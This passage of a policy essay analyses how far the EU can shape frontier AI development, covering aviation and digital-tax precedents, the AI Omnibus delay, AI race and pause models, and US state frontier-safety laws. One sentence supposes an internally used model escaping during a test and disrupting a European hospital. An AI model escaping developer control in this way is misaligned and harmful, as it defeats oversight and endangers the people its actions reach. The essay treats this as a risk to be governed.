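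China, India, Russia and the United States objected. China forbade its airlines to take part and, according to Airbus, held back orders for long-haul aircraft worth billions of dollars. Airbus and several European airlines then asked the leaders of France, Germany, Britain and Spain to stop the dispute from escalating. The US Congress passed a law allowing the government to prohibit American airlines from complying.

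In November 2012 the Commission proposed suspending the permit requirement for flights to and from countries outside Europe, to give the UN's aviation organisation a year to agree on a global scheme. The organisation agreed on a weaker one in 2016, and in 2023 the EU extended its exemption to the end of 2026. Airlines still need permits for flights within Europe.

The precedent is most relevant to the AI Act's duties on conduct abroad. The legal basis is similar because developers, like airlines, come under the rules by choosing to serve Europe. But winning in court did not protect the aviation rule from retaliation. Foreign governments may object more strongly to EU rules on safety tests in California than to rules on what a company offers in Paris. However, opposition to the AI Act has so far been narrower, and China has no obvious reason to defend American developers.

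### Digital taxes kept and dropped

Several countries tax the revenue that large internet companies earn from local users. France introduced a 3% tax in 2019 and kept it after the United States threatened tariffs of up to 100% on $2.4 billion of French goods. Britain kept its 2% tax in a trade deal with Washington in May 2025. But Canada announced that June that it would repeal its tax, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it and just before the first payments were due.

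Canada sends about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, a far larger share than Britain or France sends. Dependence on the American market therefore seems to matter more than size alone.

The EU has never adopted a common digital tax. The Commission proposed one in 2018 but shelved it to allow global negotiations, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*. The Commission put a second plan on hold in 2021 after American objections. Euronews' *EU budget* (2026) reports that in November 2026 António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, revived the idea to help fund the next budget. His version would cover companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue, at least €50 million of it in Europe.

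The US government objected again. In June Trump had already threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries planning digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. France, Italy, Spain and Denmark supported a common tax, but Ireland opposed it and Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands were reluctant. Von der Leyen saw "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*. But the leaders did not agree on any new revenue, according to B.T.'s *Costa tror fortsat på budgetaftale efter dybt splittet EU-topmøde* (2026).

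American pressure may have hardened the opposition, but it can't fully explain the failure. EU taxes need unanimous approval from member states, and Ireland, the European base of many American technology companies, has its own reasons to resist.

### Retaliation and unequal exposure

A large market helps a government answer tariffs with its own. The EU sets tariffs for all its members, so if the United States singles out Danish goods, exporters in Kentucky or California could lose sales in 27 countries. If Denmark set its own tariffs, they would affect few American companies. In July 2025 EU governments approved counter-tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, but the Commission suspended them after the Turnberry agreement.

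The EU has also had an Anti-Coercion Instrument since 2023, though it has never used it. The instrument covers cases in which a foreign government uses trade or investment to force a change of policy. The Commission investigates, and the Council then decides by qualified majority whether coercion has occurred. If negotiations fail, the Commission can restrict the country's access to public contracts and investment, and its trade in services as well as goods. Services matter because the EU buys far more of them from the United States than it sells there.

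The EU came close to using its Anti-Coercion Instrument in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, six of them EU members, during a dispute over Greenland. The European Parliament stopped work on the Turnberry agreement, and France called for the instrument's use. Trump withdrew the threat within days. Falling share prices and talks within NATO may also have influenced him, but the case shows that other members will consider retaliating on behalf of a small one.

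Members depend unequally on trade with the United States, which makes them less willing to carry out such threats. In 2024 Ireland's goods exports to the United States equalled about 13% of its economic output, compared with under 4% for Germany and under 2% for France. A general American tariff would therefore hurt Ireland far more, even though much of what it exports is medicine made by American companies.

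The US can also target products that matter to particular member states with tariffs. In March 2025 Trump threatened a 200% tariff on European wine and spirits because the EU planned to tax American whiskey. France, Italy and Ireland objected to the EU's plan, and the Commission removed bourbon from its tariff list. No single government can veto the use of the Anti-Coercion Instrument, but Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Ireland together have more than the 35% of the EU's population needed to block a qualified majority.

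### From company letters to the AI Omnibus

The campaign to delay the AI Act grew out of the debate on competitiveness that followed the Draghi report. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on civil liability for harm caused by AI. In July more than 40 company leaders, including those of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause, and the duties on model providers began on schedule in August.

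Pressure continued over the high-risk rules, which were due to start a year later. Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause in June, and Draghi did the same in September. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The rules would begin 6 or 12 months, depending on the type of system, after it confirmed that technical standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for the rest.

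The Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. They dropped the link to standards and fixed the dates at the latest possible ones, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation. The EU published the law on 24 July, shortly before the original high-risk rules would have applied on 2 August. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes this timing as "at the very last minute". The approaching deadline probably helped those who wanted a delay, since blocking the amendment would have left companies facing rules without standards.

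| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | After the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
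| AI in machinery | Covered directly by the AI Act | Safety requirements under machinery law |
| AI that makes intimate images without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) notes that the extra time for marking content doesn't apply to systems that reach the market after 2 August. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* describes a change that moves AI requirements for machinery into separate Commission rules.

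The EU also added obligations. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* describes a new ban, which followed a scandal over sexualised images of real people that xAI's Grok chatbot had produced. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the changes. A commentary in National Law Review warns companies against treating the law as a broad pause. The warning is right for model providers, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers over them six days after the AI Omnibus entered into force.

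### Missing standards or surrender

According to FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg, the official reason for the delay was to have standards, guidelines and national authorities in place before enforcement began. A company that follows a harmonised European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal duty. Without one, the maker of a recruitment tool must decide for itself how to satisfy a general requirement such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and an authority may later disagree. The Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations to finish the standards by April 2025, but most of the work was still incomplete that autumn.

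Critics thought the EU had yielded to companies and to Washington. In November 2025 more than 120 civil society groups condemned as a historic rollback of digital rights the wider package of digital reforms, which also included changes to data protection law. Companies also supply many of the experts who write the standards, so they can help cause a delay if they want one.

The lack of standards for high-risk systems is a good reason to treat them differently from models, whose providers already had a Code of Practice. But it doesn't explain why lawmakers removed machinery from the Act's direct reach, or why they chose the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, under which the rules could have started earlier if the standards were ready. Fixed dates make planning easier, but companies get the full delay even if they don't need it.

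There is better evidence that the EU gave in to European industry than that it gave in to the United States. American officials had attacked the Code of Practice, the DMA and the DSA, and the EU kept all three. The postponed rules affect banks, employers and manufacturers in every member state, though the delay also benefits American suppliers.

### Which rules bend

The EU has changed rules more readily before companies had to bear their full cost. It suspended the permit requirement for long-haul flights before April 2013, when airlines would have had to hand over their first permits. Lawmakers likewise postponed the high-risk AI rules before companies had to comply with them. Companies that have already paid to comply have less reason to demand repeal, as in Vogel's California effect.

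| Rule | Who bears most of the cost | Stage when pressure grew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMA and DSA | A few mostly American platforms | Already applied | Law kept, modest fines |
| Carbon permits for long-haul flights | Airlines worldwide, and Airbus through lost orders | Before the first permits were due | Suspended |
| EU digital tax | Large, mostly American companies | Proposal | Not adopted |
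| High-risk AI rules | Companies in every member state | Adopted, not yet applied | Postponed |
| Duties on AI models | A few mostly American developers | Shortly before they applied | Kept on schedule |

Timing can't be the whole explanation, because European companies also asked for a delay to the model duties before those took effect, and the Commission refused. Those duties apply to few companies, most of them foreign, so fewer European employers and governments had a strong reason to oppose them. Mistral AI, which is French, is an exception, and France had already tried to soften the rules for foundation models in 2023. If Europe had several developers of Mistral's size, more governments might want the duties relaxed.

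The EU would have to pass a new law to repeal the model duties, but the Commission can weaken their effect just by imposing a small fine, accepting a vague commitment or postponing a case. Outside pressure therefore threatens enforcement more than the text of the law. Majone argues for delegation on the grounds that an independent enforcer can resist governments that want leniency. That argument is less convincing here because the Commission both enforces the AI Act and negotiates the EU's trade agreements.

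## What a bloc can change about a race run mostly outside it

Even if the Commission resists outside pressure and enforces the AI Act in full, the law will protect Europeans from some harms much better than from others. The Act is a market rule, so it can keep out unsafe products. If a chatbot on sale in Europe helps customers plan attacks, the Commission can order its provider to improve the safeguards or withdraw it. But a model that a developer uses only in its California offices could escape during a test, or thieves could copy it, and it could then disrupt a European hospital without ever being sold in Europe.

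Suppose that each of five frontier developers has a 1% chance of causing a severe accident in a given year, or roughly 5% together. Four of them sell in Europe, half of their risk comes from models on sale there, and European rules halve the risk from those models. The total then falls by

4 × 1% × ½ × ½ = 1 percentage point,

to 4%. Stricter rules for the same models could remove at most one more point. To get below 3%, the bloc would have to influence the fifth developer, or the models that the other four keep to themselves.

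### How rivalry erodes safety

Developers take risks partly because they fear that a rival will finish first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

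If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the leader's margin, Δ. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The leader stays ahead only if overtaking isn't worthwhile, so the highest safety level it can afford is

s = Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster to 60%. If the lead exceeds the enmity, the leader takes every precaution.

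Extra teams tend to make this worse because they shrink the lead. If capabilities are spread at random over a fixed range, the average gap between the top two teams is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams can take more risks when they know more about each other's progress. Their model assumes that the winner takes everything and that teams choose their precautions only once. Real developers release a new AI system every few months and lose customers if it misbehaves, which gives them a reason for caution that the model omits.

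### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that two rival states may each want a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in almost every economically relevant task. In their model, each state can either pause, with no risk, or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. They measure the harm a catastrophe does to a state, C, against the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. C can be far greater than 1, unlike the harm from losing the race. Four situations are possible, depending on C, the gap between the states, the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

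| Situation | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, because racing isn't worth the danger |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears losing more than it fears catastrophe |

A simplified version shows why C matters. Take two equally capable states, and suppose that the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, let its chance of winning rise to 80%. Racing is then worth

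0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.68 − 0.12C,

which is less than 0.5 when C is above 1.5. If the loser would still get 0.3, because some of the benefits spread, C has to exceed only 0.75. A smaller winner's advantage therefore makes a pause easier to sustain, as Roussel and colleagues also find.

The paper concludes that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly perceive the danger. Its evidence is largely open letters, expert surveys and polls, which are weak evidence of how the American or Chinese government values the risk. The relevance of the paper's formal result depends on this evidence, although the result itself does not. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for such a prohibition.

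### How long a pause could last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country that pauses while its rival continues. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. As it catches up, it has less to copy, so it takes 12 months to draw level. In this model, the leader can therefore pause alone for up to a year without falling behind.

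In the simulations, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months, and 27% if both pause for that long. A joint pause can last longer, and at 24 months the chance falls to 7%. But this assumes that the first country to finish development ends the danger from both programmes. If the follower goes on developing its own AI, the chance after the same 24-month pause is 79%. Gan calls the numbers illustrative. Several, including the 75% risk for a single country developing at full speed, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

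A joint pause needs monitoring because each side would gain by secretly continuing. With Gan's payoffs, a country gets 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 if the other side catches it and the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

Cheating becomes harder to detect in time the longer a pause lasts, because computing capacity keeps growing. A follower that cheats could catch up in 12 months at the start of the pause, but in under six after two years. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating faster, which costs more, and after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes any agreement unworkable from the first day.

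Slowing only the leader can backfire. In one simulation, a monthly ceiling on risk made the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but made one more likely worldwide, because the follower caught up when both had highly capable AI. A strict European rule might have a similar effect if it slowed American developers that depend on European customers but not Chinese developers that earn little in Europe. The AI Act's present duties are probably too light to slow any developer that much.

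### A market instead of a competitor

None of these models includes a participant like the EU, which buys a lot of AI but doesn't lead the race. The EU has no frontier programme to pause, but it can try to change what the competitors stand to gain or lose.

If European customers accounted for 15% of the value of winning and the EU excluded the developers of any state that raced, racing in the winner-takes-all example would be worth 0.8 × (0.85 × 0.85 − 0.15C). A state would then prefer to pause once C exceeded 0.65 instead of 1.5, which is a large effect for a modest share of the market. The effect disappears if the prize is military supremacy, because a government that expects to dominate its rivals will give little weight to lost software sales. The EU would also have to maintain the ban against a state that had just built the world's most powerful technology.

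Market access is more relevant to competition between companies, because they want customers, but the content of the rule also matters. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models three laboratories that share the risk of catastrophe while competing for a commercial prize. In the model, they reach the end of the critical period of development in 18 months when they race, and in 69 months under a common limit on the share of computing they use to make models more capable. The limit lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. Requiring every laboratory to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing lowers the chance only to 53.6%, because the laboratories still race. A laboratory that slows down alone also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

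The AI Act requires safety work but doesn't limit the speed of AI development, so on this model it would leave most of the danger in place. The same applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on audits that six companies signed in September 2026. But the laboratories in Gan's model ignore income from customers during the race, so the model can't show what a threat to close the European market would achieve.

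### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

Jurisdictions that host the laboratories have more direct power over them. When American authorities forced Anthropic to take its latest models offline in June 2026, von der Leyen could only respond that Europe and the United States should be "strong partners in AI" (The Sun Daily, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’*, 2026).

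American states have used this power more cautiously. In 2024, California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, which required extensive testing and a way to shut models down. The governor vetoed it over fears for the state's competitiveness, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with at least 10^26 operations. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), these developers must publish transparency reports and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the law protects whistleblowers.

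New York and Illinois followed the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois added annual independent audits.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if harm is imminent |
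| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

These laws cover developers' internal use of models, which the AI Act mostly misses. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use, as the text in Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* shows. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the same duty in Illinois. The draft published by the Illinois General Assembly defines a frontier developer as one that trains models, so the duties don't depend on a sale.

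A single state can therefore bind frontier developers, even if it has the most to lose from their leaving. But fear of competition seems to have affected how much California required of them. The $1 million penalty is a weak deterrent, since a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns that much in about ten minutes. The laws also let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Illinois, which hosts no leading laboratory, went furthest. Jurisdictions with no laboratories to lose may find it easier to be strict, which would help explain the EU's position too.

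Each later law was at least as strict on incident reports as the one before, so the three states have not raced to the bottom. Developers had reasons to accept this. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the common template as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it called "reverse federalism".

### Federal attempts to override the states

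The greater threat to these laws has come from the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and withholding some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considered onerous (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

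Colorado shows that such pressure can work. The state replaced its 2024 law on AI systems in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it but before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

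In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have frozen, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. In exchange, it would have required large frontier developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months. Developers that failed to comply could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft. Its safety part, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Trahan's office said this would bring the subject of the California, New York and Illinois laws under federal control.

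The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Trahan then proposed a federal minimum that states could exceed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If Congress adopts such a minimum, American states will have more freedom to set strict rules for models than EU members have under the AI Act.

### Reaching laboratories from Europe

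The EU could require developers to test and secure all their models, including unreleased ones, as a condition of selling any frontier model in Europe. This would stop a developer from selling Europeans a weaker model while keeping a stronger one outside the rules, as it can now. A host state could help by recognising the European requirements. For example, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer as complying with certain state duties if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

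But such a condition can threaten a developer only with the loss of its European sales. A developer that expects its secret lead to bring in more than the $3 billion of yearly European profit in the earlier example would leave. Washington would also probably respond to a rule on unsold American models as it did to the carbon charge on long-haul flights. A condition that requires security and incident reports, which cost little, is more realistic than one that requires long delays.

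Europe has a more physical source of power in ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship one to China. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could restrain AI most easily by tracking new chips and concentrating them in monitored data centres, because a few factories and suppliers control production. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates halting the development of superintelligence, but the supply chain's concentration is not in dispute.

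Using ASML's machines to put pressure on American developers would be much harder than denying them to China. The Dutch government, not the Commission, issues the export licences. The machines go to chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan, so a ban would also reduce the supply of chips for European phones and cars. Installed machines would keep working for some time, and the United States could retaliate by withholding the machines' light sources, which ASML makes in San Diego. The threat of a ban is therefore credible mainly as part of an agreement with Washington.

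Control of chips also loses value as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. He also notes that training a model may take 10,000 or more chips, but running a copy takes only a few. Controlling new chips therefore won't contain a dangerous model that already exists.

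Public money avoids some of these conflicts because developers choose whether to accept it. The EU has 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to computing, and is preparing seven larger "gigafactories". Von der Leyen expects these projects to mobilise about €30 billion, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026). In return for access, the EU could require users to run safety tests, protect their models and share incident reports. But the companies that most need supervision have little need for this computing, since America's biggest technology companies are spending more than 20 times that €30 billion this year alone. If the gigafactories did produce a serious European competitor, it could make the race more dangerous, as an additional team can in the Armstrong model.

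Funding safety research avoids this problem. Canada and Germany have promised Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero up to $300 million for work on safe AI, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Published findings could help every developer, including those that never sell in Europe. But the findings only help if developers adopt them, and developers may refuse if a safer method makes their models less capable.

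Governments can also share the work of evaluating models. In September von der Leyen announced joint work with Canada, Britain and other partners on evaluation, verification and early warning, as Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports. Britain could contribute experienced testers and the EU its legal right to demand access. If shared methods also made inspections cheaper, a pause between the leading powers could last longer under Gan's model. But his monitoring cost covers only money and staff, not the military secrets that inspectors might learn, which may be the main reason a government refuses inspections.

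Evaluation results could even intensify competition. A laboratory that learns its rival is only weeks ahead has more reason to cut corners on safety, as in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Evaluators can reduce this danger by warning governments about specific hazards without publishing a ranking, but governments that want their own companies to win may pass the information on.

### A club that penalises outsiders

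*Climate Clubs* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus, proposes a way to deal with countries that benefit from an agreement without joining it. Members adopt a common minimum carbon price and put the same small tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, no effective agreement formed without penalties. With a modest carbon price, a tariff of a few per cent brought in most regions, because staying out cost more than cutting emissions. At the highest carbon price he tested, many regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff.

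An AI club could set a common safety standard and impose tariffs on countries whose developers ignored it, or block those developers' AI services. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, worked partly by restricting members' trade in those chemicals with non-members. The United States, a leading producer of the chemicals, supported that treaty from the start, but an AI club would begin without the leading AI producer.

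The club would also have limited leverage over the United States, because its tariffs would be small compared with American investment in computing. The EU bought about $370 billion of American goods in 2024, so a 3% tariff would raise at most $11 billion a year, while American technology companies are investing $670 billion. Nordhaus wanted to change trade law to permit the tariffs and prohibit retaliation, but the United States has already threatened tariffs over much smaller European fines. A club might still influence middle-sized countries that host data centres and depend on trade with Europe.

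### The push for a global pact

European leaders have asked for global rules throughout 2026. In July the EU told the first UN dialogue on AI governance that cooperation should prevent a race "whereby technological advances are pursued at any cost", according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), a report by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. But in early September all G20 members backed American principles that favour existing regulators and rules on demonstrated rather than hypothetical harms (TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026)).

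Later that month about 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Finland, Norway, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey, signed a statement at the UN. The signatories proposed exploring an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The same day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, had already said that Washington would not accept regulation of American companies that kept the United States from outpacing China, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*.

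The EU renewed its push for global AI rules after the American midterms. On 16 November the Financial Times' *EU renews push for global AI rules after midterms weaken Trump* (2026) reported that Brussels thought a weaker president and voters' anger at technology companies had improved its chances. According to Uuk's summary of the report, von der Leyen saw an opportunity to work with Congress but expected it to take time, and Virkkunen was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

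Congress can't negotiate a treaty for the president, and ratifying one takes two thirds of the Senate, so the Democrats, who will have 56 seats, would need 11 Republicans. A new Congress could more easily pass domestic rules, such as the FRONTIER Act, that resemble Europe's. Governments could then recognise each other's audits without a treaty.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a smaller step, a Technology Stability Board. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that it would evaluate AI models before their release. The proposal is based on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 to monitor the world's financial system and recommend rules. On 3 December, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the new board urgent but did not say whether governments had agreed to create it, according to Global News'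 *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

The Financial Stability Board makes recommendations that its members, including the United States and China, carry out through their own laws and regulators. It can't give orders to banks itself. A similar board for AI could start without a treaty, and the AI Office could use its findings to demand changes to a model on sale in Europe. For a model that an American company uses only internally, the board would still need the company's cooperation or an order from an American authority.
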